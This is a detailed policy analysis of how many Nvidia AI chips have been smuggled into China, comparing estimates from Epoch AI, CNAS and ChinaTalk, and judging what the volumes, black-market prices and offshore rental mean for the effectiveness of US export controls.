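Strict enforcement adds a lot to the US lead if China's chip industry struggles, but fairly little if it succeeds. The case for buying time therefore depends heavily on the controls over chipmaking equipment, which are harder to evade by smuggling. The lithography machines that Chinese factories rely on to print their best chips cost roughly $100 million each, according to FDD Action, and need constant servicing by engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. The equipment controls also affect memory. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that the best tools would have "supercharged" China's production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. A smuggled Nvidia server gives one customer more compute but does not help China make more servers.

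## How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Exporters have little reason to find out where their products end up, because they face criminal penalties under American law only for wilful violations. When CNAS studied the problem in 2025, BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law reportedly limited what they could investigate inside China. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists happened to find.

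The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute at that time. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is roughly right as a share of global supply, but the chips matter more to China, which has much less compute.

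Epoch AI reached its figure by two methods. Tracking chips that left the lawful supply chain outside China gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, while looking at the dealers who sell the chips inside China gives about 700,000. The two estimates should be close, because nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages.

### Scaling up the known cases

The first method begins with twelve cases that indictments and press investigations brought to light. The smallest involved a college student with six old A100s. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up nearly 90% of the H100e total: the alleged Super Micro scheme (about 141,000) and chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find at Megaspeed (about 111,000).

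Epoch AI first adjusts these numbers down. Prosecutors gave a figure of only $510 million for the Super Micro servers that reached China, but said that most of the $2.5 billion went there, so the researchers assume that between half and all of it did. For Megaspeed, they assume anything from none to all of the missing chips. They then subtract about a fifth to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. Finally, they scale the result up by dividing it by the detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that has been discovered.

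A rough version of this is easy to do by hand. The middle of each range is about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the other ten cases add 28,000. After the one-fifth discount, about 152,000 H100e remain. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Estimated total (H100e) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

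Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every uncertain input at random many times and records the spread of the results. Its median is a little lower than the hand calculation at a 25% detection rate, and its 90% interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Those limits are very close to the table's estimates for detection rates of 80% and 10%, so nearly all the uncertainty in this method comes from the detection rate.

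Epoch AI's main text says it assumed a range of 10% to 80% for that rate, with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the range in the note. If the researchers used a lognormal distribution, as they did for the number of dealers, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but about 28% for 10% and 80%. The choice of range affects only the low end of the estimate, which by hand calculation is 250,000 H100e at 60% and 190,000 at 80%.

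The researchers based the 25% detection rate on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), arguing that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling. Intercepting a shipment is hard, but investigators who catch a repeat offender once can often trace the earlier shipments too. That seems right for schemes run through invoices and purchase orders. But tax authorities receive regular filings from taxpayers, whereas BIS mostly doesn't know who owns the controlled chips abroad, which suggests a lower rate. Several large newspapers have also investigated chip smuggling, which suggests a higher rate.

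A 25% rate also implies that about 460,000 H100e moved through schemes nobody has reported. That would take more than three schemes as large as the alleged Super Micro one, or about 160 of the average size of the ten smaller cases. Neither is absurd, but a billion-dollar scheme is probably much easier to notice than a sale of 200 chips. If so, applying the same 25% to the two biggest cases as to the small ones makes the estimated total too high.

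### The missing Megaspeed chips

With a one-fifth discount and a 25% detection rate, every H100e in a reported case adds 3.2 H100e to the total. A single large case such as Megaspeed, where the evidence is still disputed, can therefore change the estimate a lot.

Nvidia's auditors failed to find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips were B200s, so together they equal 111,000 H100e. In the hand calculation, a 25% detection rate gives a total of 430,000 H100e if none of these chips went to China and 785,000 if all of them did. At a 10% detection rate, the gap between these totals grows to almost 900,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling.

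Chips that an auditor cannot find are not necessarily in China. Nvidia has since visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and says it has now identified nearly all of the chips. Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". If so, Epoch AI's allowance for Megaspeed is too high. However, Grunewald points out that Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. In November Megaspeed hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), so the count is not yet settled.

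Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 (reported in Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of Megaspeed's known imports, about $34,000 a chip, that would be around 23,000 chips, some of which may already be counted in the 136,000.

Grunewald cites a second, larger allegation from The Information, based on two people who know a senior Megaspeed executive, that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases. If none were, and all of them were moved before 2026, counting each as one H100e would raise the hand calculation by about 770,000 H100e.

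That would be the wrong way to use the report, because a 25% detection rate already assumes that most smuggling is hidden. When a hidden scheme comes to light, the researchers should mostly count its chips as known instead of hidden, which raises the detection rate. The method's weakness is that if they keep the rate fixed, each newly discovered chip adds four to the estimated total, even if the estimate already included it among the hidden chips.

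### Counting the dealers

Epoch AI's second method, taken from Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 for CNAS, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Grunewald and Fist started with the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 dealers, of which reporters had verified 25, and used a range of 38 to 150, roughly half to double that count. Their own search of three Chinese websites found 132 listings for banned chips or servers, which they considered consistent with about 70 dealers. They assumed each dealer sold between 17 and 1,000 chips per month.

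The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month per dealer, or 117,000 chips a year. The low ends give under 8,000 chips a year and the high ends give 1.8 million. Grunewald and Fist's published median estimate was about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

Sales per dealer are the least certain input. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of their range. If all 75 dealers sold at that rate, the total would be only 15,000 chips. The rest of the estimate is an allowance for big sellers. There is good reason to include one, since reporters found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a dozen deals like those would exceed the average dealers' combined sales. But nobody knows how many such deals there were. Grunewald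 and Fist also warn that they modelled the ways smuggling could succeed but not the ways it could fail, so their number may be too high.

The other route in their model is through real cloud companies that divert part of their orders. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers used this route in 2024 alongside the dealers. If Megaspeed did send the missing chips to China, it used this type of scheme and diverted about 37% of its chips.

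For 2024, Epoch AI uses much the same ranges for dealers and sales. For 2025, it widens the range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also raises the maximum sales per dealer for the months when the US government blocked the H20, since the Financial Times found one seller that sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Then it scales the result up to account for chips that never pass through a dealer. Its median estimate is 700,000, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

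Financial Times reporting provides a partial check on Epoch AI's central estimate that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025. The newspaper reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in China during about three months of the H20 ban, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would total about 176,000, just over a third of the estimate. The two figures are compatible because the reporters surely missed some sales, but demand was unusually strong in those months, so the full-year figure may be too high. Most of the smuggling in the 2025 estimate has not been observed directly.

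To combine the two methods, Epoch AI averages random draws from each, giving more weight to the known cases. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite that weighting. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so averaging the draws pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one method is often paired with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified if the two methods' errors are independent, but the methods partly rely on the same cases, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in China may have come from the alleged Super Micro scheme. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

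### Why agreement between the estimates means little

The third public estimate is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology. The three look fairly similar in H100e:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% interval for the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 (from about 140,000 chips) | not covered | not covered | not covered |
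| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

(Epoch AI's two years do not add up to its total because the medians of separate distributions generally don't.)

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, each worth only about a third of an H100. ChinaTalk used their estimate of 140,000 chips but counted each chip as one H100e, which adds nearly 40,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumed fewer A100s in 2024, and for 2025 it assumed that about half of the chips were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. Epoch AI's total is about a quarter higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined when measured in chips, and almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's when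 measured in H100e.

Epoch AI's assumption about 2025 has some support. The Financial Times called the B200 the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the black market, and the Super Micro indictment describes shipments of B200s from April. But dealers have a reason to advertise the newest chips most heavily, and nobody has a representative sample of what they sold.

The agreement between the three estimates is weak confirmation because they aren't really independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI also took the number of dealers and their sales from CNAS. All three draw on the same few newspaper investigations. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

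The estimates also change a lot in response to news. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public, although no additional chips had crossed the border. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist saw an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. After a year of press reports, their median was 11 times that. Revising an estimate in light of new evidence is sensible, but revisions this large suggest that the next scandal could change the numbers a lot again.

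### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on journalists or assumptions about dealers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a separate Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

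Smuggling would produce such a gap. A smuggler leaving Malaysia has a reason to lie about the cargo, particularly since 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips. The buyer in China has much less reason to lie, because Chinese law doesn't ban the trade. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a case where someone had declared servers bound for another Asian country as electrical components to avoid detection.

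Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries usually record where they are going next. A lawful sale of Malaysian servers through Singapore or Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Many servers also contain no AI chips. Juniewicz's title describes the data only as "consistent with" smuggling, and they don't support a much stronger claim.

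If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled AI servers, though, it would amount to about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 per chip, the price Epoch AI's case list implies for H100s, or about 180,000 at the Super Micro mix of H100s and B200s. One country's trade would then account for roughly half of the low end of Epoch AI's interval. This makes a total in the low tens of thousands hard to believe, and supports one of at least a few hundred thousand once other routes are included. The estimate is too rough to distinguish 400,000 from a million, because nobody knows what share of the trade goes through Malaysia or how much of it Chinese customs records. Adding the Malaysian figure to the other estimates could count some chips twice, since several of the known cases also ran through Malaysia.

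C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found far less in a stricter search of public records, which counted only shipments and contracts whose documents named restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or China. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". The shipments' value is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap, which is unsurprising if smugglers seldom name banned chips in their paperwork.

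### Smuggling in 2026

No public estimate of the total covers 2026 yet. If smuggling continued at the pace Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the total would pass 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026. Epoch AI did not make that forecast, and in April it noted that investigators had recently disrupted several large operations and that Washington had loosened some rules, both of which could reduce smuggling.

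More cases have emerged since then, though much of the evidence may concern earlier years. Prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each held eight chips, that is about 7,300 chips, or roughly 18,000 H100e if they were all B200s. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents describe the AI company Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. Neither case is in Epoch AI's list from April. These cases and the Malaysian seizure in October show that banned chips were still being moved or used, but not how many arrived this year.

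## How the verdict changes with the volume assumed

Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled compute runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and someone could reasonably call the controls a success at the low end and a failure at the high end. For both ends and the central estimate of 660,000, this section gives smuggled chips' share of the compute in China, their share of the world's compute, the leakage rate, and the time that smuggling saved China. Epoch AI published the three volumes and rough versions of the two shares. The leakage rates and the time saved come from separate calculations using Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's figures, so they are only as reliable as those figures.

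### What else China has

All four calculations require a count of the compute that China got without smugglers. ChinaTalk estimated every source:

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Offshore rental | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
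| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Almost half of the legal imports are H20s. China bought about 1.5 million of them, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of the domestic total, but they are not entirely domestic. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found Korean memory and TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China bought legally or made itself about 1.2 million H100e of AI chips. Epoch AI puts the reported smuggling cases at almost 300,000 H100e and describes them as a quarter of that legal and domestic supply. The parts add up to the same total: 460,000 from legal imports, about 710,000 from Huawei in 2024 and 2025, and about 35,000 from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer. ChinaTalk's total is about 1.36 million because it includes more of the small designers. The choice makes little difference,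 and the calculations below use 1.2 million.

ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and likewise arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Legal imports, domestic chips and rental account for 2.4 million of that, which leaves about 400,000 for smuggling. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million, the total would be 4 million. This is only mild evidence against the high end, because the interval for rental alone is 1.2 million wide.

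### A third of China's compute and 3% of the world's

The other input is the world stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and thinks that chips from the designers it leaves out make up less than 10% of the global stock. That puts the total between 20 and 22 million H100e.

| Smuggled compute as a share of | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
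| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute inside China | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| World stock of 20 million | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8% |

The middle column contains the two figures people quote most often. Its 660,000 smuggled H100e are a third of China's compute but about 3% of the world's, because all the compute in China, including smuggled chips, is only about 9% of the world total. Critics of the controls can cite the first figure, and Nvidia can cite the second to call smuggling insignificant.

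Neither figure shows whether the controls work. If Washington had banned the H20 from the start and nothing else had changed, China would have had 224,000 fewer H100e of legal chips, and the smuggled share of its compute would have been 40% instead of 35%. The number that critics quote would have made the controls look less effective, even though they were stricter and left China with less compute.

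The world share is just as unreliable in the other direction. If Chinese companies would have bought only a tenth of the world's AI chips under open trade, smugglers could have replaced every chip that the controls blocked by delivering about 1.5 million H100e, which is under 8% of the world stock. The fact that nearly all of Nvidia's chips go where they should is therefore weak evidence that the controls work.

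China's share of the world's AI compute can also be used to test the assumed smuggling volumes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips and offshore rental. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page summarises a newer estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes. With the low, central and high volumes of smuggling, China's share at the end of 2025 would be about 7%, 9% and 14%. The customs figure is closest to the central estimate, but this could be a coincidence, since the customs data may run into 2026 and may miss some smuggled servers.

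### How much of the gap smugglers filled

Written out in full, the leakage rate is

leakage rate = smuggled compute ÷ (foreign compute China would have bought − foreign compute it bought legally)

China legally bought 460,000 H100e, but how much it would have bought without export controls is a guess. The most natural starting point is China's past share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI puts it at about 19% of data centre sales in the period when Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, which were only slightly weaker than the chips it sold elsewhere. The share was about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025, when Chinese customers could lawfully buy only the H20. The 19% figure is the better guide to what China would buy under open trade.

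A fifth of the world stock would be 4 million H100e, which is probably too high, because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and ChinaTalk believes that none of those chips are in China. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total compute by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 12 million H100e, and a fifth of that is 2.4 million. Someone who thinks Beijing would have steered companies towards Huawei even under open trade might assume only 10% of the world stock, or 2 million.

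| Chinese imports under open trade | Kept out by the controls | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 million H100e | 3.54 million | 8% | 19% | 45% |
| 2.4 million H100e | 1.94 million | 15% | 34% | 82% |
| 2 million H100e | 1.54 million | 19% | 43% | 104% |

At the central volume, smugglers replaced less than half of what the controls kept out under all of these assumptions. At the low volume, they replaced less than a fifth. The replacement rate approaches 100% only when the highest volume is combined with the lowest counterfactual.

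Even that combination is implausible. A rate of 104% means that Chinese companies bought more foreign chips, smuggled and legal combined, than they would have if all sales had been legal, even though smuggled chips usually cost more and come without the manufacturer's support. If smugglers delivered 1.6 million H100e, Chinese demand at ordinary prices was almost certainly well above 2 million, and the true rate was below 100%.

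The same reasoning casts doubt on the lowest counterfactual at other volumes. If 660,000 H100e were smuggled, China had about 1.86 million H100e on its own soil, and its companies rented perhaps another million abroad. They got this much despite high prices, long waits and, in many cases, having to use chips they didn't prefer, so they would probably have wanted more than 2 million if every Nvidia chip had been on open sale. Some of the domestic chips would have sold anyway, because Beijing wants a chip industry, but probably not most of them.

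According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. If those orders represent the demand that smuggling left unmet, the controls had blocked legal sales of 2 million H100e plus whatever was smuggled, and the leakage rates are 13%, 25% and 44% for the three volumes. When supply is short, companies often order more than they expect to receive, and some of the orders were surely meant for growth in 2026, so unmet demand at the end of 2025 may have been smaller and the leakage rates higher. But it is hard to see why companies would order two million chips of an older generation if smugglers were already meeting demand.

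I would put the rate at the central volume somewhere between a fifth and a third. That is a serious leak, but it still leaves most of the denied compute outside China.

The controls also reduced what Chinese companies got for the money they spent legally. They paid almost $18 billion for H20s worth about 220,000 H100e, or roughly $80,000 per H100e. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 sold for about $28,000 in 2024, so the same money would have bought around 640,000 of them. By this measure, the controls left China with over 400,000 fewer H100e from the H20 purchases alone, almost two-thirds of the central estimate of smuggled compute. The true loss was smaller, because the H20 has fast memory that buyers were willing to pay for.

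A change in the rules can also move the leakage rate when smuggling stays the same, so a rising rate doesn't prove that smugglers have become more effective. Suppose Washington had licensed a million H200s before the end of 2025 and Chinese companies had taken delivery. With a counterfactual of 4 million, the controls would have kept out 2.54 million H100e instead of 3.54 million, and the central rate would have risen from 19% to 26%.

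### How much time smuggling saved

Another way to judge the volume is to ask how long China would have needed to acquire the same compute without it. If the stock of compute doubles at a steady pace, the answer is

months gained = doubling time × log₂(stock with smuggling ÷ stock without)

If 660,000 H100e were smuggled, China's stock was 1.86 million H100e instead of 1.2 million, or 1.55 times as large. Smuggling therefore added 0.63 doublings (log₂ 1.55) to the stock.

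Nine months is now a better estimate than seven for how long total computing capacity takes to double. Epoch AI's older figure was that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means doubling every seven months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means doubling every nine months. That figure describes new chips rather than the total stock, but when sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. Epoch AI also found in November that 8-bit compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

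| Doubling time | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 months (current) | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 7 months (average since 2022) | 2 months | 4 months | 9 months |

These figures measure time at the world's pace. Another measure is when the world's total stock reached the same levels. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly sales, added together, put that stock at 1.2 million H100e in about October or November 2023, 1.86 million around the end of January 2024, and 2.8 million in late April. By this measure, smuggling moved China forward by three months at the central volume and six at the high one. These gains are smaller than the earlier figures because the world was adding compute unusually fast in those months. At the end of 2025, even with 660,000 smuggled H100e, China had about as much compute at home as the entire world had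 owned two years earlier.

The smuggled volume represents much more time at China's own pace, because its legal and domestic supply has grown more slowly than the world's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026. At that rate, Huawei would need about nine months to match the central smuggling estimate, four months for the low one and 22 months for the high one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, a rate that would match the central estimate in about ten days.

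The gain lasts only if smuggling keeps pace with the rest of China's stock. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025 and the rest of the stock had grown 2.5-fold the next year, the advantage from those 660,000 H100e would have shrunk from six months to less than three. To keep it at six, smugglers would have to increase their deliveries 2.5-fold every year, from about 480,000 H100e in 2025 to 1.2 million in 2026. Smuggling may have grown about that fast between 2024 and 2025, when Epoch AI's median estimates of the annual volume tripled and its count of new installations worldwide grew 2.7-fold. But one year of growth is too little to call a trend, especially since the H20 was temporarily banned during 2025.

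### What H100-equivalents leave out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that H100e is an imperfect proxy for real performance. The main problems pull in opposite directions.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed understates the value of China's legal imports for inference. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably the stronger chip for inference because it can read its memory quickly. If each H20 counts as one H100, the legal and domestic stock rises from 1.2 million H100 equivalents to about 2.5 million, and the central estimate for smuggling falls from 35% of the compute in China to 21%. Smuggling therefore mattered less for inference than the 35% share implies. The controls also denied China less than the leakage table implies, at least until April 2025, because the H20 was legal for most of that time.

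Software has the opposite effect, because China's domestic chips look stronger on paper than they are in use. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips, partly because the programming tools for Chinese ones are, as Epoch AI describes them, bug-prone and poorly documented. The AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on hand, but could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia. If domestic chips deliver half of their paper performance, a figure invented for illustration, smuggled chips would make up 44% of China's usable compute. But some smuggled chips also underperform. Nvidia will not service them, and nobody outside China knows how well local repairers cope.

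The growth rates depend on the unit too. Epoch AI found that in the year 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips have better memory and faster links. That is a doubling every five and a half months. For companies that mainly want to run AI agents, a given stock of older chips falls behind much faster than it does when measured in H100e. Smugglers' customers are probably less affected than H20 owners, since about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

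### Adding offshore rental

The calculations so far leave out offshore rental, which is probably larger than smuggling. ChinaTalk's central estimate is 1.03 million H100e, most of it in South-East Asia. The largest item there is a cluster in Malaysia that the American company Oracle built and ByteDance uses. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) reaches a similar order of magnitude, estimating that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%.

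The case for futility is much stronger if rental counts as leakage. Smuggled and rented compute together total about 1.7 million H100e at the central estimates. That is 48% of the compute the controls kept out under the highest counterfactual, 87% under the middle one and 110% under the lowest. Someone who accepts the middle counterfactual could fairly say that by the end of 2025 Chinese companies had nearly as much foreign compute as they would have had under open trade.

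There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Chinese companies would have rented some compute abroad even without the controls, because ByteDance and others have customers outside China to serve. That rental isn't leakage, and a consistent counterfactual would include it. Second, most of the leakage in this calculation comes from a route that Washington had left open. The result is therefore evidence that the rules were badly designed, which a new rule can fix, but it is only weak evidence about whether smugglers can defeat a ban. King concludes that the restrictions on chip sales appear to be working on the whole.

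The rental estimate is also the weakest of ChinaTalk's four. It relies on press reports and tender documents, plus a multiplier for undiscovered contracts. If rented compute is at the low end of the estimate's interval, 600,000 H100e, smuggled and rented compute together would be 36% of what the controls kept out under the highest counterfactual and 65% under the middle one.

### Disagreement about Huawei

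The verdict depends partly on China's domestic output, which affects how much compute China would have without smuggling. Estimates conflict even for past years. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips, while the investment research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, and suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. If 200,000 were the total, China's stock without smuggling would be about 820,000 H100e instead of 1.2 million, and smuggled chips would make up 45% of its compute at the central volume.

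Forecasts differ by even more. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, in line with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. About half use slower memory that is easier for Chinese companies to make. Most of the rest rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or that smugglers have supplied since. Epoch AI thinks the stockpile will run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would reach only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of what Nvidia ships.

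The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic about Huawei. It says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which implies that Huawei starts from less than 0.5% of it. Epoch AI's overall figure for 2026 is close to 4%. The two may be counting different chips, because Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's lead in 2026 would be nearly 200 to 1 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and a hundredfold increase from there would bring Huawei to about half. They agree more closely on the next few years. The Council estimates that three million H200s would exceed everything China could produce until 2028 or 2029, and three years of production at about a million H100e a year would give roughly the same total.

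If these forecasts are right, smuggled chips will remain a large part of China's supply for several years. Smuggling at the estimated 2025 rate would equal more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. None of the three volumes includes smuggled memory, which could also matter. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 11 million H100e in 2028 if smugglers brought in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Huawei gets from Chinese factories. It considers smuggling that much memory, worth more than $40 billion, implausible, but a tenth of that amount would still roughly double Huawei's output.

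On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. At that rate, Huawei would need only two or three weeks to produce as much compute as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

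## What smuggling costs Chinese buyers in money and time

The leakage rate counts chips but doesn't measure what buyers paid or how long they waited. If the controls had no effect, smuggled chips would sell for about the same price as legally sold chips and reach China soon after launch.

### Black-market prices from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Its list of cases gives both prices for two deals. One dealer sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28%. In the other deal, about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million sold for $103 million, a premium of 106%.

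Despite the gap between those premiums, the buyers paid similar prices per chip, about $48,000 in the larger deal and $51,500 in the smaller one. The $120 million order for 2,400 H100s comes to $50,000 per chip. The premiums differ mostly because the lawful price used for comparison is $37,500 per chip in the larger deal but only $25,000 in the smaller one. The lower figure is close to the price of an H100 on its own, while smuggled chips mostly come in complete servers. If $37,500 is the right comparison for all three deals, the premiums were between 28% and 37%.

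In mid-2025, the dealer Gate of the Era was selling racks of B200s for about 50% above American prices, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation from that summer.

The best price history is for servers containing eight B300s, a later Blackwell chip. In *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, a Reuters report, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) found that one cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about 7 million in April 2026. Over the same months, the American price rose only from about $500,000 to $550,000. By June the Chinese price had passed 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* compares that with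 an American price of about $400,000.

Prices then rose much further. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million on November 9. On November 26, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

Dividing each deal or server price by the number of chips gives the following premiums:

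| Date | Hardware | Per chip in China | Per chip at lawful prices | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | 4,800 chips, one deal | $48,000 | $37,500 | 28% |
| 2024–25 | About 2,000 chips, one deal | $51,500 | $25,000 | 106% |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | $73,000 | $62,500 | 17% |
| April 2026 | B300 server | $128,000 | $69,000 | 86% |
| June 2026 | B300 server | $138,000 | $50,000 to $69,000 | 100% to 175% |
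| November 2026 | B300 server, highest price | $425,000 | $71,000 to $85,000 | 400% to 500% |

The November figure is the top of the range of sellers' asking prices, so ordinary deals were probably cheaper. Downing's headline also refers to a "rack", which could hold more than one server, although $2.8 million fits the later single-server prices fairly well. The rise from late 2025 to June is better supported, because Reuters and the Financial Times each found it by talking to people in the trade.

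### What moved the premium

At the end of 2025, the price evidence supported the critics. A Chinese company could apparently get one of Nvidia's newest servers by paying less than 20% more than an American company would, so judged by price, the controls looked like a small tax.

Enforcement changed this within a few months. Pan and colleagues' sources said that prices had been climbing since early 2026, but rose sharply after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March and black-market supply dried up. In the autumn, new limits made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies under new contracts, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* on November 3. The BIS rule on remote access took effect on November 19.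 Companies that could no longer rent abroad had more reason to bid for servers at home.

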